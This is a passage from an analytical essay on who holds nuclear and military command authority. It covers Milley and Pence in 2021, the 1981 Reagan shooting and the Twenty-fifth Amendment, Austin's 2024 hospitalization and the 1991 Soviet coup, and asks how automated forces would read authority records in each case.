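Three days later a mob attacked the Capitol while Vice President Mike Pence was presiding over the electoral count. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in a recorded interview with the House committee that investigated the attack that Pence telephoned two or three times and gave "very explicit, very direct, unambiguous orders" to get the National Guard there. According to an internal Pentagon timeline obtained by AP, Pence told Miller at 4:08 p.m. to clear the Capitol. But Miller testified to another House committee that Pence was not in the chain of command and had not directed him to do it.

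Miller had the stronger legal position. A vice president has no command over troops while the president is in office and able to act, so Pence's instruction was authentic and lawful in content, but not authorized. It also came after Miller had approved mobilizing the whole District of Columbia Guard, which he did at 3:04 p.m., according to the Pentagon's published timeline, although the troops did not reach the Capitol until after five. Miller did not need an order to do this, because presidents have delegated control of that Guard to the defense secretary since 1969. The House committee found no sign that Trump gave an order to deploy the Guard that day. According to Milley, Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, told him they had to kill the narrative "that the Vice President is making all the decisions".

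An automated unit with a correct list of commanders would have ignored Pence. That would have done no harm if the unit accepted Miller's order, but a unit built to act only on the president's personal order would have stayed where it was.

On January 8 Milley spoke by video with his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, whom he had also called on October 30. Later that day House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called Milley to ask about Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. She wrote to House Democrats the same day that she had discussed with him how to stop "an unstable president" from ordering a strike. Both sides left a written record of the call. Afterward, Milley summoned a group of officers to his office to review the launch procedures.

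On January 12 Milley and the other seven members of the Joint Chiefs signed a memo to the whole force. They condemned the riot as an assault on the constitutional process, told the troops to obey lawful orders, and stated that Joe Biden would become commander-in-chief on January 20, "confirmed by the states and the courts, and certified by Congress". The memo is public, and nobody disputes its contents. It works as an authority record in plain English because it gives the next commander, the date and the grounds. The chiefs could write it without choosing a winner because Congress had finished the count five days before.

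### Two accounts of Milley's meeting

The public learned of the January 8 meeting in September 2021 from *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. They interviewed people on "deep background", meaning they used what they heard without naming their sources. Milley told senators that he had spoken to Woodward. When members of Congress asked whether the book portrayed him accurately, he said he had not read it.

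Two Republicans, Charles Grassley and Jim Banks, quoted the book's most damaging lines in a 2022 letter to the Pentagon's inspector general, which the Office of Senator Grassley (2025) published with a later letter. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) and the Salina Post (2021) report the book's claims about the China calls and Pelosi. Milley gave his own account in a memo (Milley, 2021, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*) and in his sworn statement of September 28, 2021, printed in the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021).

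| Point | *Peril* | Milley's memo and testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Who came | Senior operations officers from the command center, most of whom had never been in his office | The vice chairman, a watch officer from the command center, the Joint Staff's director and its heads of intelligence and operations, and others |
| Why | To get a promise not to act on the president's orders without checking with him | To refresh everyone on procedures that the staff practiced daily |
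| How they left it | Each officer answered "Yes sir", which amounted to an oath | Nobody changed the process, and he did not put himself in the chain of command |
| Trump's mind | Milley was certain of a serious decline and agreed with Pelosi about it | He was not qualified to judge the president's mental health |
| Calls to Li | Secret, with a promise to warn China of an attack | Coordinated with the defense secretary's staff; eight people joined the October call and eleven the January one |

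Milley has the stronger evidence on whether the calls were secret. He named the officials who helped arrange them, and summaries circulated within the government afterwards. But he weakened his case on the promised warning when he told members of Congress that, while assuring Li that no attack was coming, he had said he would call him. Miller told Fox News that he had never authorized such a call, while Milley testified under oath that he had coordinated it with Miller's staff. Both statements could be true if Miller's staff did not tell him much.

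The two accounts of the meeting differ less than they appear to in the table. In both, Milley summons the officers, takes them through the procedure and reminds them that he has a part in it. According to newspaper quotations from the book, he told them to follow the procedure no matter what anyone told them, and added "I'm part of that procedure". Those words are consistent with his version. Only the claim that nobody was to act without him would put him in breach of the law, and it appears only in a book that relies on unnamed sources, although Grassley and Banks note that nearly all the interviews for it were taped.

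### The statute on the chairman's role

Section 152 of Title 10 of the US Code makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the highest-ranking officer in the armed forces but forbids him to exercise military command over the Joint Chiefs or any of the armed forces. Section 151 makes him the principal military adviser to the president and the defense secretary. Under section 162, the chain of command runs from the president to the defense secretary to the combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run operations, unless the president directs otherwise. But section 163 allows the president to route his communications with those commanders through the chairman.

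Milley pointed out in his memo that the command plan Trump signed routes communications through the chairman "unless otherwise directed". The memo also describes a "decision conference" as part of the nuclear procedure, in which the defense secretary, the chairman, legal counsel and others join a call to verify the order, make sure the president is fully informed, and discuss legality and proportionality. Milley described his role as being in the "chain of communication". Greenberg and Jacobson (2021) likewise found in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* that the chairman is outside the chain of command by law but belongs in the discussion under Defense Department guidelines.

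The chairman's defenders are right that he could remind officers to include him. Most of the people in the room worked for the Joint Staff, which the chairman manages, and telling his own staff to follow the written procedure was not a coup.

Suppose Trump had called the command center, given the right codes and said that Milley was not to join. Officers who had promised to follow the procedure could have gone ahead, because the president had excluded him. Officers who had promised to check with Milley first would have had to break their word or hold up a valid order. If that was what they promised, Milley gave himself a veto that no statute grants him, and his critics are right. It is still unclear whether he tried to take control or only asked officers to keep him informed, as the opinion article in The Japan Times (2021) reported.

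Grassley and Banks also point out that Schlesinger was a civilian and second in the chain of command, so "pulling a Schlesinger", as Milley reportedly described his own plan, was quite a different act for a general with no command. They also asked whether Milley went first to Miller, the civilian in charge. In the memo and in his opening statement, Milley recalled telling Miller at once about Pelosi's call, but he did not mention telling him about the meeting with the officers.

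They also argue, less convincingly, that Milley had nothing to guard against because he swore he was certain Trump did not intend to attack China. A general can be sure that his president has no plan to attack a particular country and still worry about what the president might do in a rage. That worry is, however, hard to reconcile with a procedure meeting that was supposedly routine.

Milley's assurances to Pelosi were weaker than they sounded. He told her that the president "doesn't launch them alone" and that there was no chance of an "illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch". But she was worried about an order from the president himself, which would have been authorized. The conference gives other people a chance to argue with him, but by Milley's own account the president remains the sole authority, and nothing in Milley's memo gives anyone else on the line a vote.

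Official inquiries have not settled what Milley told the officers. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2023) answered Grassley and Banks that May. Robert Storch, the inspector general, wrote that his office had examined four books, Milley's sworn testimony and many records, and that he had personally read hundreds of pages. He decided that further inquiry was not warranted but gave no reasons. He mentioned no new interviews with the officers from the meeting.

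In January 2025, days after Trump fired Storch, the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, withdrew Milley's security detail and ordered the inspector general to examine his conduct and help decide whether to demote him in retirement, according to MPR News' *Defense secretary pulls Trump critic Gen. Milley's security clearance and protective detail* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s acting inspector general reviewing order of Mark Milley investigation* reported that the inspector general's office was reviewing the request. In *Warren Statement on Hegseth Directing DoD IG to Go After Gen. Milley*, Senator Elizabeth Warren called it retaliation against a general who had refused to "blindly defer" to Trump. Grassley and Banks asked again that May for answers to their old questions, according to Shane (2025), *Senators demand new investigation into former Gen. Milley’s conduct*. In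 February 2026, Newsmax's *Hegseth Orders Removal of Army Adviser Linked to Milley* (2026) still listed the review among Hegseth's actions against Milley. No finding had become public by early December.

### Bills to limit sole authority

Congress could replace these arrangements with law. The best-known proposal, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, has been before Congress since 2017. Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* reproduces its operative text. The bill would forbid spending federal money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike. A strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have both confirmed to the president beforehand that an enemy has already used nuclear weapons against the country, its territories or its allies.

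The definition would give the chairman a legal part in a nuclear decision for the first time. He would confirm whether a nuclear attack had taken place but would have no say about the president's state of mind, so an unstable president responding to a real attack could still order anything he liked. On a plain reading, an attack has not taken place while the missiles are still in the air, so the bill would seem to rule out launching on warning, which the present fast procedure exists to allow. Supporters of the present system also worry about allies, some of whom rely on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional war goes badly.

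Sirota tells people who say Trump would ignore such a law that it is also addressed to the military. An officer could refuse to carry out a first strike unless he saw proof that Congress had authorized it. That would give Hering at least part of what he asked for. A shorter bill from Warren and Representative Adam Smith would declare that the United States does not use nuclear weapons first, but it would not provide for an authorization that an officer could check.

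The war against Iran revived the issue in 2026. In April, after Trump threatened to wipe out Iran's civilization, more than 80 Democratic lawmakers urged his cabinet to remove him under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, according to Common Dreams' *As Trump-Iran Truce Frays, Dem Leaders Pursue Yet Another Round*. Both houses had already rejected resolutions to stop the war. Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* that by November more than 200 organizations were asking Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran. None of the bills to limit the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike has become law.

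### People agreeing to telephone one another

The check in both years was an agreement among officials to telephone one another. The 1974 agreement, if there was one, was probably between the secretary of defense and one general. The 2021 agreement was between the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a group of staff officers. None of them had the legal power to stop the president, but they could make sure that more people heard the order, which would take time, and any of those people might object.

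General Robert Kehler, a former head of the command that runs the nuclear forces, testified to a Senate committee in 2017 that if he doubted that an order was legal, he would tell the president he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he didn't know.

Software could reproduce the telephone call by holding an order until devices belonging to the defense secretary and the chairman had answered, and by recording who was on the line. It would place the call every time, even if an impatient president told it not to. It could also check for a signed authorization from Congress, similar to the document in Markey and Lieu's bill.

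But the designer would have to decide what happens when the chairman does not answer. Milley's officers may well have left his office without settling whether they had promised to inform him or to wait for him. A program needs a rule for whether to proceed or keep waiting after, say, three minutes without an answer. If it proceeds, the president can get around the check by preventing the chairman from answering. If it keeps waiting, the chairman has the veto that section 152 seems to deny him, and an enemy could block a launch by jamming his telephone. The protection from requiring two officials to agree also depends on who those officials are. Trump replaced Esper with Miller ten weeks before the end of his term, and a system that required the defense secretary's key would have accepted Miller's.

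Automation would remove the duty officer who might stall, and it would also make the check much harder to improvise. Milley set up his meeting within hours of Pelosi's call, without asking anyone's permission. With an automated force, he would have needed someone to change the software. The president's appointees could refuse if they controlled the changes. But if the generals controlled them, a chairman could lock the president out in an afternoon, whether he sincerely feared for the country or wanted to take over.

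## The 1981 shooting of Reagan and the rules for an incapacitated leader

In 1974 and 2021, officials could only guess at the president's state of mind. On March 30, 1981, Ronald Reagan was unconscious on an operating table with a bullet in his lung, so officials knew he could not command. The Twenty-fifth Amendment, part of the Constitution since 1967, lets a vice president take over in such a case. Government lawyers prepared the papers to invoke it that afternoon, but nobody signed them.

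The evidence for that day is unusually good because Richard Allen, Reagan's national security adviser, put a tape recorder on the table of the White House Situation Room, where several cabinet members had gathered. He published extracts in The Atlantic twenty years later, as Internet Scout's *The Day Reagan Was Shot* (2001) noted, and his Hoover Institution article (2001) includes them with his commentary. The Reagan Library holds much longer transcripts, which are rough drafts and often identify a speaker only as "Voice". Allen chose what to publish and had little patience with Secretary of State Alexander Haig, but the drafts mostly agree with his extracts.

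### The afternoon by the clock

John Hinckley shot Reagan outside a Washington hotel at about 2:30 p.m. Secret Service agent Jerry Parr pushed the president into his car and told the driver to head for the White House, then redirected the driver to George Washington University Hospital when he realized that Reagan was hurt, according to the Reagan Library's *March 30, 1981*. Reagan walked into the hospital and collapsed.

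Vice President George Bush was flying over Texas when Haig reached him on a bad line and shouted at him to turn around, but the plane had to refuel first. It could exchange secure written messages but had no secure voice line, according to an exchange in the annotated transcript of the first tape, the Reagan Library's *March 30, 1981* (1981).

At about 3:30 Edwin Meese, the president's counselor, called the Situation Room from the hospital. He confirmed that in Bush's absence Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger held the "national command authority", the term then used for those at the top of the military chain. Haig's job was to calm other governments.

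The sources disagree about when Reagan was in surgery. The White House put the start at about 4 p.m. Dennis O'Leary, who spoke for the hospital that evening, put it between 3:30 and 3:45 and the end at about 5:30, according to the Reagan Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 4)* (1981). At about 6:15, some 45 minutes after the end time O'Leary gave, officials in the Situation Room still believed the operation was going on.

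They also received a false report that James Brady, the press secretary, had died, and the room fell silent in prayer for him. Brady was alive and in surgery. The news agencies carried the same false report, which they got from a spokesman for the Senate Republican leader.

Bush landed at Andrews Air Force Base at 6:30 and reached the White House half an hour later. He chose to take a helicopter to his official residence and drive from there instead of landing on the White House lawn. One speaker on the third tape praised the choice because it kept things "lower key".

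### Haig at the lectern

While Bush was still in Texas, Haig thought that Reagan was not yet on the operating table, and David Gergen of the White House staff told him that Reagan was. Haig replied that in that case "the helm is right here", in his own chair, "constitutionally", until Bush arrived. Allen writes that the others knew this was wrong, because three people were ahead of Haig in the line of succession, but saw no point in starting a quarrel.

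Then Larry Speakes, the deputy press secretary, told reporters that he could not say who was running the government. Haig hurried upstairs and took Speakes's place at 4:14 p.m., according to the official text of his remarks, Haig (1981), *March 30, 1981*. He told them that "constitutionally" the secretary of state came third, after the president and the vice president. He said that until Bush returned, "I am in control here, in the White House", and that he would check with Bush if something came up.

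Haig defended himself in his memoir, which Time excerpted as *Alexander Haig*. He wrote that he had meant only that he was the senior cabinet officer present, and that he should have said "traditionally" or "administratively" instead of "constitutionally". His first point is fair, because his full sentence was more modest than the famous part of it. The second is harder to accept, because on the tape he had already said "constitutionally" to Gergen off camera.

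The memoir also describes Allen agreeing with Haig that they had to get Speakes off the podium. Allen answers that the tapes contain no such exchange. He had taken the recorder with him when he left the table, so it probably would have recorded it. Fred Fielding, the White House counsel, was kinder to Haig, telling interviewers that history had given him "a wrong label" and that it was a shame to remember anyone for a single moment (Fielding, 2004).

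### The dispute over the alert

Haig also told the reporters that no alert measures were "necessary at this time or contemplated". But Weinberger had already said at the table that he would ask the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a standby alert of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. When Haig asked what kind of alert he meant, Weinberger assured him that it would not raise readiness.

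When Haig came back, Weinberger reported that bomber crews were moving to their planes and that the nearest Soviet submarine was about two minutes closer than normal. "I'm not a liar," Haig said. He asked whether this raised the Defcon level, the military's five-step readiness scale, on which five is the lowest. Weinberger didn't think it did, formally. Allen presumed they were still at Defcon five, and Weinberger agreed, although the Strategic Air Command was always at four.

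The episode is more dramatic in Haig's memoir than on the tapes. In the memoir, Weinberger abruptly announces that he has raised the alert status of the forces, and Haig is shocked. On the tapes, the alert first comes up as a plan, which Haig questions and seems to accept. In both accounts, Weinberger ends up denying any formal change in alert status.

Weinberger's account also changed. He first attributed the move to the submarine, then told Haig that the reason was "the incident", meaning the shooting. According to the Reagan Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 3)* (1981), someone who was evidently Weinberger briefed Bush that evening and again gave the submarines as the reason. This time the speaker said the crews had gone only to their alert room, not to their planes. An automated force would at least have logged the exact setting Weinberger chose.

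Haig pressed Weinberger on why they were discussing whether to launch the airborne command post, a Boeing 747 fitted out for running a war. Weinberger replied that "until the vice president actually arrives here, the command authority is what I have". Haig laughed and said, "You'd better read the Constitution." Allen had made sure to bring a copy of the Constitution, along with nuclear codes and the recorder, according to CBS News.

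### Two different lists

Under the Constitution and the Presidential Succession Act, Haig, as secretary of state, was fourth in line for the presidency, behind Bush, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. The military chain of command is separate and runs from the president through the defense secretary. It does not include the secretary of state, and it includes the vice president only when he is acting as president.

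People in the room kept confusing the order of succession with the command structure. On the first tape, someone asks who has control, specifying "Not order of succession but the Command Structure". The reply is that the vice president, who isn't there, has control and that the succession goes to the secretary of state. In the Reagan Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 2)* (1981), someone tells Weinberger that he has the command authority but that Haig "has the succession authority", though Haig had neither. Another speaker asks what the Constitution says "when the right man is not available to make a decision", and nobody on the tape answers.

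Weinberger had the better case, because a defense secretary can move bomber crews on his own authority. But he too was wrong to treat Bush's arrival as the moment when command would pass. Without a declaration under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, Bush still could not command anybody when he returned. Reagan kept the president's powers, including sole authority over nuclear weapons, but could not use them from the start of the anesthetic until his head cleared. Presidents can approve secret instructions for such an emergency in advance, as Gerald Ford did on his first day, but outsiders do not know what Reagan's instructions allowed.

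The nuclear equipment was in better order than the legal rules for an incapacitated president. A military aide with a nuclear briefcase was traveling with Bush, and Allen's group sent for a duplicate from a closet. But Reagan needed his own code card to identify himself to the Pentagon. Hospital staff cut off his clothes, as Washingtonian's *The Saving of the President* (1981) describes. In the usual account, the FBI then took his belongings, including the card, as evidence and was slow to return it. In Allen's published extracts, people ask about the briefcase several times but never about the card.

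An automated force that checked an authority record for its commander would have found Reagan listed throughout the day. It could have accepted Weinberger's alert, but any action that required the president's order would have had to wait. A force built to switch to the vice president whenever the president stopped responding would have given Bush command without any legal basis. A force built to switch on reports of the president's death would have needed a more reliable source than the one behind the false report of Brady's death that reached the Situation Room.

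### Why nobody signed the papers

The amendment offers two ways to transfer power while a president is alive. Under section 3, the president declares in writing that he cannot do the job, and the vice president acts as president until he declares the opposite. Under section 4, the vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments make the declaration for him.

The government had done some preparation. About a month before the shooting, the Justice Department had asked a young lawyer, Cass Sunstein, to write a memorandum on the 25th Amendment. But ADST's *Al Haig and the Reagan Assassination Attempt* (2014), from an oral history archive of American diplomacy, describes officials improvising with "no real protocol in place". After the shooting, Sunstein's boss whispered to him that Reagan was in worse shape than the public statements suggested. Sunstein recalls in *The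 25th Amendment* that he then typed two declarations himself to keep the secret, one for Reagan to sign and one for Bush and the cabinet, and sent them to the White House in a sealed envelope. A New York Times reporter soon telephoned to ask whether the department had sent over two such memoranda.

Reagan had less than an hour in which he could have invoked Section 3 of the 25th Amendment. He was awake and joking until he was given the anesthetic, and O'Leary estimated that he spent no more than 40 minutes in the hospital before surgery. He was already unconscious when Fielding told the Situation Room that someone was preparing the paper.

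Section 4 remained possible. Invoking it required Bush and seven of the thirteen department heads, and by Allen's account five department heads were in the room. But Fielding later told a study commission that some of the cabinet "didn't even know about the 25th Amendment" and that he could see their eyes glazing over when he raised it (Los Angeles Times, 1989). On the third tape, a speaker who was evidently Attorney General William French Smith warned the others that a president could not hand over part of his powers informally: "He is the President or he isn't." He was also unsure who counted toward the majority, since Reagan had given cabinet status to people who ran no department.

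*Ignoring Section 4* (Safire, 1983) reports that Fielding raised the matter with Haig and Bush's chief of staff at 4:30 p.m. The decision really lay with Reagan's closest aides. On the second tape, Haig asks what happened to the letter and learns that Richard Darman, a White House aide, will keep it because James Baker, Reagan's chief of staff, wants him to. Later someone tells the room not to discuss a transfer at all, because press speculation was the last thing "the powers that be" wanted. An unnamed speaker on the third tape, who may be Baker, was confident that Reagan would not want the matter "blown up" and expected him to be able to make decisions by morning.

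The one pressing item was a bill on dairy prices that Reagan had to sign by the next day. Aides considered using a signing machine. But Reagan signed the bill himself the next morning, with a tube in his nose and a slightly shaky hand, according to a press clipping in the Reagan Library. Safire reports that aides decided on April 3 not to use the 25th Amendment.

Their medical forecast was good, but nobody could have been sure of it at 4:30, and the people in that room were worried about Soviet submarines and a possible invasion of Poland. They accepted a night without a working commander-in-chief to avoid alarming the public. DocsTeach's *Letter to Transfer Power After the Assassination Attempt on Reagan* points out that no one had considered using these provisions before, which made a first use look more drastic than it was.

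The same fear came back in July 1985, before a three-hour operation on Reagan's intestine. The Los Angeles Times' *White House Won’t Switch President’s Power to Bush During Surgery* reported that the White House had decided against a transfer, and noted that using the amendment could "create a sense of crisis". Reagan did eventually sign a letter handing Vice President Bush his powers for a few hours, though he wrote that he did not think the amendment was meant for such short absences. Hardly anyone was alarmed when George W. Bush later used section 3 for colonoscopies in 2002 and 2007, or when Joe Biden did the same in 2021.

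### When the president says he is well

Nobody has ever used section 4, the only part of the amendment written for a dispute over whether the president is able to serve. Such a dispute could arise while Congress is in session if the vice president believes the president has lost his mind.

| Day | What happens | Who commands | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | The vice president and eight of the fifteen department heads send a written declaration to the Speaker and the president pro tempore | Vice president, as acting president | Very sure: he takes over "immediately" |
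| 3, Wednesday | The president sends his own declaration that he is fit | Probably still the vice president | Most scholars agree, but the wording is loose |
| 6, Saturday | The vice president and the eight send a second declaration, inside the four-day limit | Vice president | Nearly all scholars agree |
| 26, Friday | The House votes 300–135 that the president is unable to serve; the Senate votes 64–36, three short of two-thirds | Probably the president, at once | Less sure: the text does not say whether Congress may vote again |
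| 27, Saturday | The 21 days run out | President | Very sure |

If the vice president's side had sent nothing by day 7, the president would have regained his powers that day. If Congress had been out of session on day 6, it would have had 48 hours to assemble, and the 21 days would have run from that deadline. So a vice president can hold the powers against the president's protest for up to 27 days (four to respond, two for Congress to assemble and 21 for it to decide) without a two-thirds vote of both houses.

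It is unclear who holds the president's powers between Wednesday, when he declares himself fit, and Saturday, when the other side objects. The amendment provides that he "shall resume the powers and duties of his office unless" the other side objects within four days. This could mean that he resumes his powers on Wednesday and loses them again on Saturday. Most scholars, including John Feerick, a lawyer who helped draft the amendment, conclude that he has to wait. The congressional debates of 1965 support them, and so does common sense, since the other reading would move command of the armed forces back and forth within a week. But no court has ruled on the question.

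A president who took the other view could dismiss the eight department heads on Wednesday afternoon. If he has his powers back, they can no longer sign the second declaration, but otherwise the dismissals are void and the declaration counts. Whether the signatures are valid therefore depends on who was in command when he dismissed the signers, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Software could count the days and check the digital signatures on each declaration. But somebody would have to decide how to interpret the four-day period before any court had ruled on it, and that decision would determine whose orders a drone unit followed from Wednesday to Saturday.

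### Austin's hospital stay in 2024

In January 2024 the Pentagon did transfer power, one step below the president, but the White House did not know why. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had surgery for prostate cancer in December 2023, and on January 1 an ambulance took him back to the hospital with complications. The next day some of his authorities passed to his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, who was on vacation in Puerto Rico. She knew she had them but not that he was in the hospital. She and the White House learned he was there on January 4, and the public learned on January 5.

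The Defense Department's inspector general reported a year later that the episode had not harmed operations, but that the department's handling of Austin's hospital stays had unnecessarily increased the risks to national defense, including to command and control.

The main problem was that President Biden, directly above Austin in the chain of command, had no reason to check who held the secretary's authorities on January 3. Deputies often stand in for secretaries, and anyone who checked would have found the right name. But if Biden had needed a decision on a strike that day, he would probably have asked for Austin and lost time finding out that he needed Hicks.

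An automated force reading an authority record would have switched to Hicks immediately on January 2. It would have switched just as quickly if the entry had been false. People catch false entries because they know who is supposed to be in charge and object when they see another name, but for two days the president and his staff did not know enough to object.

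## The August 1991 Soviet coup and the nuclear briefcases

On the morning of August 19, 1991, Soviet radio reported that President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill and that his vice president, Gennady Yanaev, was taking over. Gorbachev was in good health. Eight officials calling themselves the State Committee on the State of Emergency were holding him at Foros, his holiday residence in Crimea, where he had refused to resign (ADST 2014). They included Yanaev, Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. The committee sent tanks into Moscow that morning and gave up on August 21. During the coup, it was unclear who could order the use of Soviet nuclear weapons, and the people best placed to know have given conflicting answers.

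### What the briefcases could send

The Soviet president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a nuclear briefcase, code-named Cheget. The president's was a communications terminal with which he could authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It connected him to Kazbek, a network that linked everyone involved in commanding the nuclear forces (Tsypkin, *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, 2004). The colonels who looked after it followed his limousine in a Volga sedan (The World, 2016).

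*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives the fullest description of the procedure. This book chapter relies heavily on Bruce Blair's research because so little about the system is public. If satellites detected enemy missiles, an alarm went to the General Staff's command post and activated the three leaders' terminals. The president could then send a "preliminary command", which connected the links of the control system so that a launch order could pass through it. Once radars had confirmed the attack, he could order a launch. His order went to the General Staff's command post rather than to the missiles, and officers there issued the actual launch order, with a code to authenticate it and further codes to release the weapons.

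The system would not accept a launch order without a confirmed attack. To strike first, the president and the defense minister both had to tell the command post to generate the attack signal by hand, so the Soviet president, unlike the American president, did not have sole authority to order a first strike.

A briefcase could send permission to launch, but the General Staff had the codes. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* compares this to the difference between owning something and possessing it. A Western analyst told the newspaper that most of the weapons could "physically be enabled without any need for authorization". Blair concludes in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* that the General Staff could start an attack with or without the politicians. He adds that permission could come from any of the three briefcases, whereas in the chapter it comes from the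 president.

### Cut off at Foros

Nine General Staff officers accompanied Gorbachev on his holiday, six to operate his nuclear briefcase and three to look after its communications. They were supposed to obey only him. They kept watch three at a time in a guesthouse about a hundred meters from where he was staying. The Russian prosecutors Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov later published the officers' testimony, and Tsypkin translates long passages of it.

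At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, the lines in the guesthouse went dead and the television went blank. One officer reached a nearby exchange by radio telephone and heard only that there had been "a breakdown". A few minutes later General Valentin Varennikov, who commanded the ground forces and had joined the plot, sent for the officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov. Varennikov told him that the lines were meant to be down, that they would stay down for 24 hours and that the president knew. When Kirillov then asked a KGB general what was going on, the general replied, "It's none of your business, keep on working."

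The off-duty officers were staying at a military resort without radio, television or telephone. When their commander, Colonel Vasil'ev, arrived the next morning to change the watch, a border guard colonel turned him away but gave his group a transistor radio. They learned from it that the country had an Emergency Committee. They doubted that Gorbachev was ill, because he was due to fly to Moscow that day and nobody had canceled the flight.

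In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff division that handled the president's terminal. He learned after 5 p.m. that contact had failed, asked someone to look into it and went home. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. By then Boldyrev had heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio and "understood what kind of a rock-slide" it was. At 8:30 his superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its crew back to Moscow, but he could not reach the crew until a deputy head of the KGB allowed the call. The crew left the residence by 2 p.m. and flew to Moscow that evening in Gorbachev's plane with the terminal, whose memory had been erased. General Staff officers collected the terminal at the airport.

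Within days, Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* relayed a more dramatic report that the men who arrested Gorbachev had seized the briefcase, giving the plotters the codes for 76 hours. In *Russian Life* (2016), Gorbachev's chief of staff, Valery Boldin, walks out with it. The officers' testimony is better evidence because they had the briefcase, although they also had reason to deny giving it to the plotters. They did give it to the General Staff, on an order that did not come from the president.

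### Who could have launched

The other two briefcases belonged to Yazov and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff. Tsypkin counts both as supporters of the coup, but only Yazov's support is certain. The Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction saying nobody had established that Moiseyev supported it, and Gorbachev said Moiseyev had not backed the plotters. Gorbachev made him defense minister on August 22 but replaced him a day later.

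Yanaev should have had a briefcase too if he was really acting president. By Blair's account, which Tsypkin cites, the rules provided a spare for the vice president if the president died or lost office, but only the military could activate it, and there is no evidence that it did. Tsypkin suggests that the generals saw no reason to hurry. Yanaev was drunk throughout the coup, and his hands shook at a press conference. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic, was resisting from the Russian parliament building. He or Gorbachev might soon be able to punish anyone who had helped Yanaev.

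The accounts of what remained possible during those three days differ widely:

| Whose account | What it claims | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The plotters had the president's codes | A member of the delegation that brought Gorbachev home, by way of the Washington Post |
| Boldyrev | Losing the president's terminal disabled the whole system | His testimony to prosecutors |
| Moiseyev | He changed the codes, which made all three briefcases useless, and controlled the arsenal himself | His interview with an Italian newspaper soon after the coup |
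| Stepankov | The generals and the KGB controlled the weapons, and no briefcase was necessary | Interviews with the officers involved |
| Blair | Yazov and Moiseyev had the power to launch | His research on Soviet nuclear command |
| Tsypkin | Operators switched off the two remaining briefcases, but the General Staff could still retaliate | The prosecutors' book and other published research |

Boldyrev's conduct counts against his version, because a man who thought his country had lost its nuclear deterrent is unlikely to have gone home for the night. He may have meant only the normal procedure, which began with the president. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* also describes a procedure for retaliating without the president. This procedure was separate from Perimeter, a reserve system for relaying launch orders by rocket. The command post could act if its equipment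 confirmed that it had lost contact with the president, sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the president had given permission in advance. The plotters had met the first condition by cutting the president's communication lines.

Moiseyev had a reason to claim that he had locked everybody out, since people suspected him of helping the plotters. If he did change the codes, he would have disabled the lawful president's briefcase along with the plotters', on his own authority. That would go further than what Mark Milley's critics accused Milley of doing in 2021.

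### The commanders' pact

In the best-known story about the nuclear weapons during the coup, the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed not to let the plotters use them. Some later retellings credit General Yuri Maksimov, who led the rocket forces, with arranging the pact.

The evidence for the agreement is weak. Tsypkin attributes the story to "well-informed sources", and his footnote cites page 83 of an unnamed work. That work could be either the 1995 memoir of Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the air force, or Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*. If it is the memoir, the story comes from a participant describing his own courage, after Gorbachev had made him defense minister in Moiseyev's place.

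Shaposhnikov had testified earlier, in February 1992, to a Russian parliamentary commission, and an American journal published the transcript as *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996). He described telling Yazov in private that the army was doing wrong, and said he would never have got out of the office if Yazov had been fully committed. He did not mention a nuclear pact in the published text. The omission proves little, because the editors cut parts of the hearing and he may not have wanted to discuss nuclear command in front of parliament.

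Another witness, General Konstantin Kobets, testified that Yazov's order to raise readiness reached nuclear missile submarines in the Arctic Ocean and that "there was no way not to do this". If the pact existed, it evidently covered launch orders but not orders to raise readiness.

Accounts also differ on how much the three commanders could have prevented. Gennady Pavlov, a veteran of the Soviet nuclear forces, told a US Senate hearing that September that political leaders gave permission, and then the chief of the General Staff and the three commanders decided whether to send the command to fire (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Command and control of Soviet nuclear weapons*, 1991). If so, a refusal by all three would have been a serious obstacle. But Blair describes a second method, in which the General Staff fires land-based missiles by remote control, bypassing the commanders and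 launch crews. A pact among the commanders could not have stopped that unless someone in the war room had joined it. Blair told the same hearing that the plotters might have managed a launch if the General Staff had given Yanaev a briefcase and at least one commander had gone along.

### If two of three briefcases had been enough

Suppose the missiles had obeyed any two of the three briefcases, with no officers in between. The Soviet system had no such rule, but designers of automated systems often like two-of-three rules, which still work if one holder dies and let the other two outvote a holder who goes rogue.

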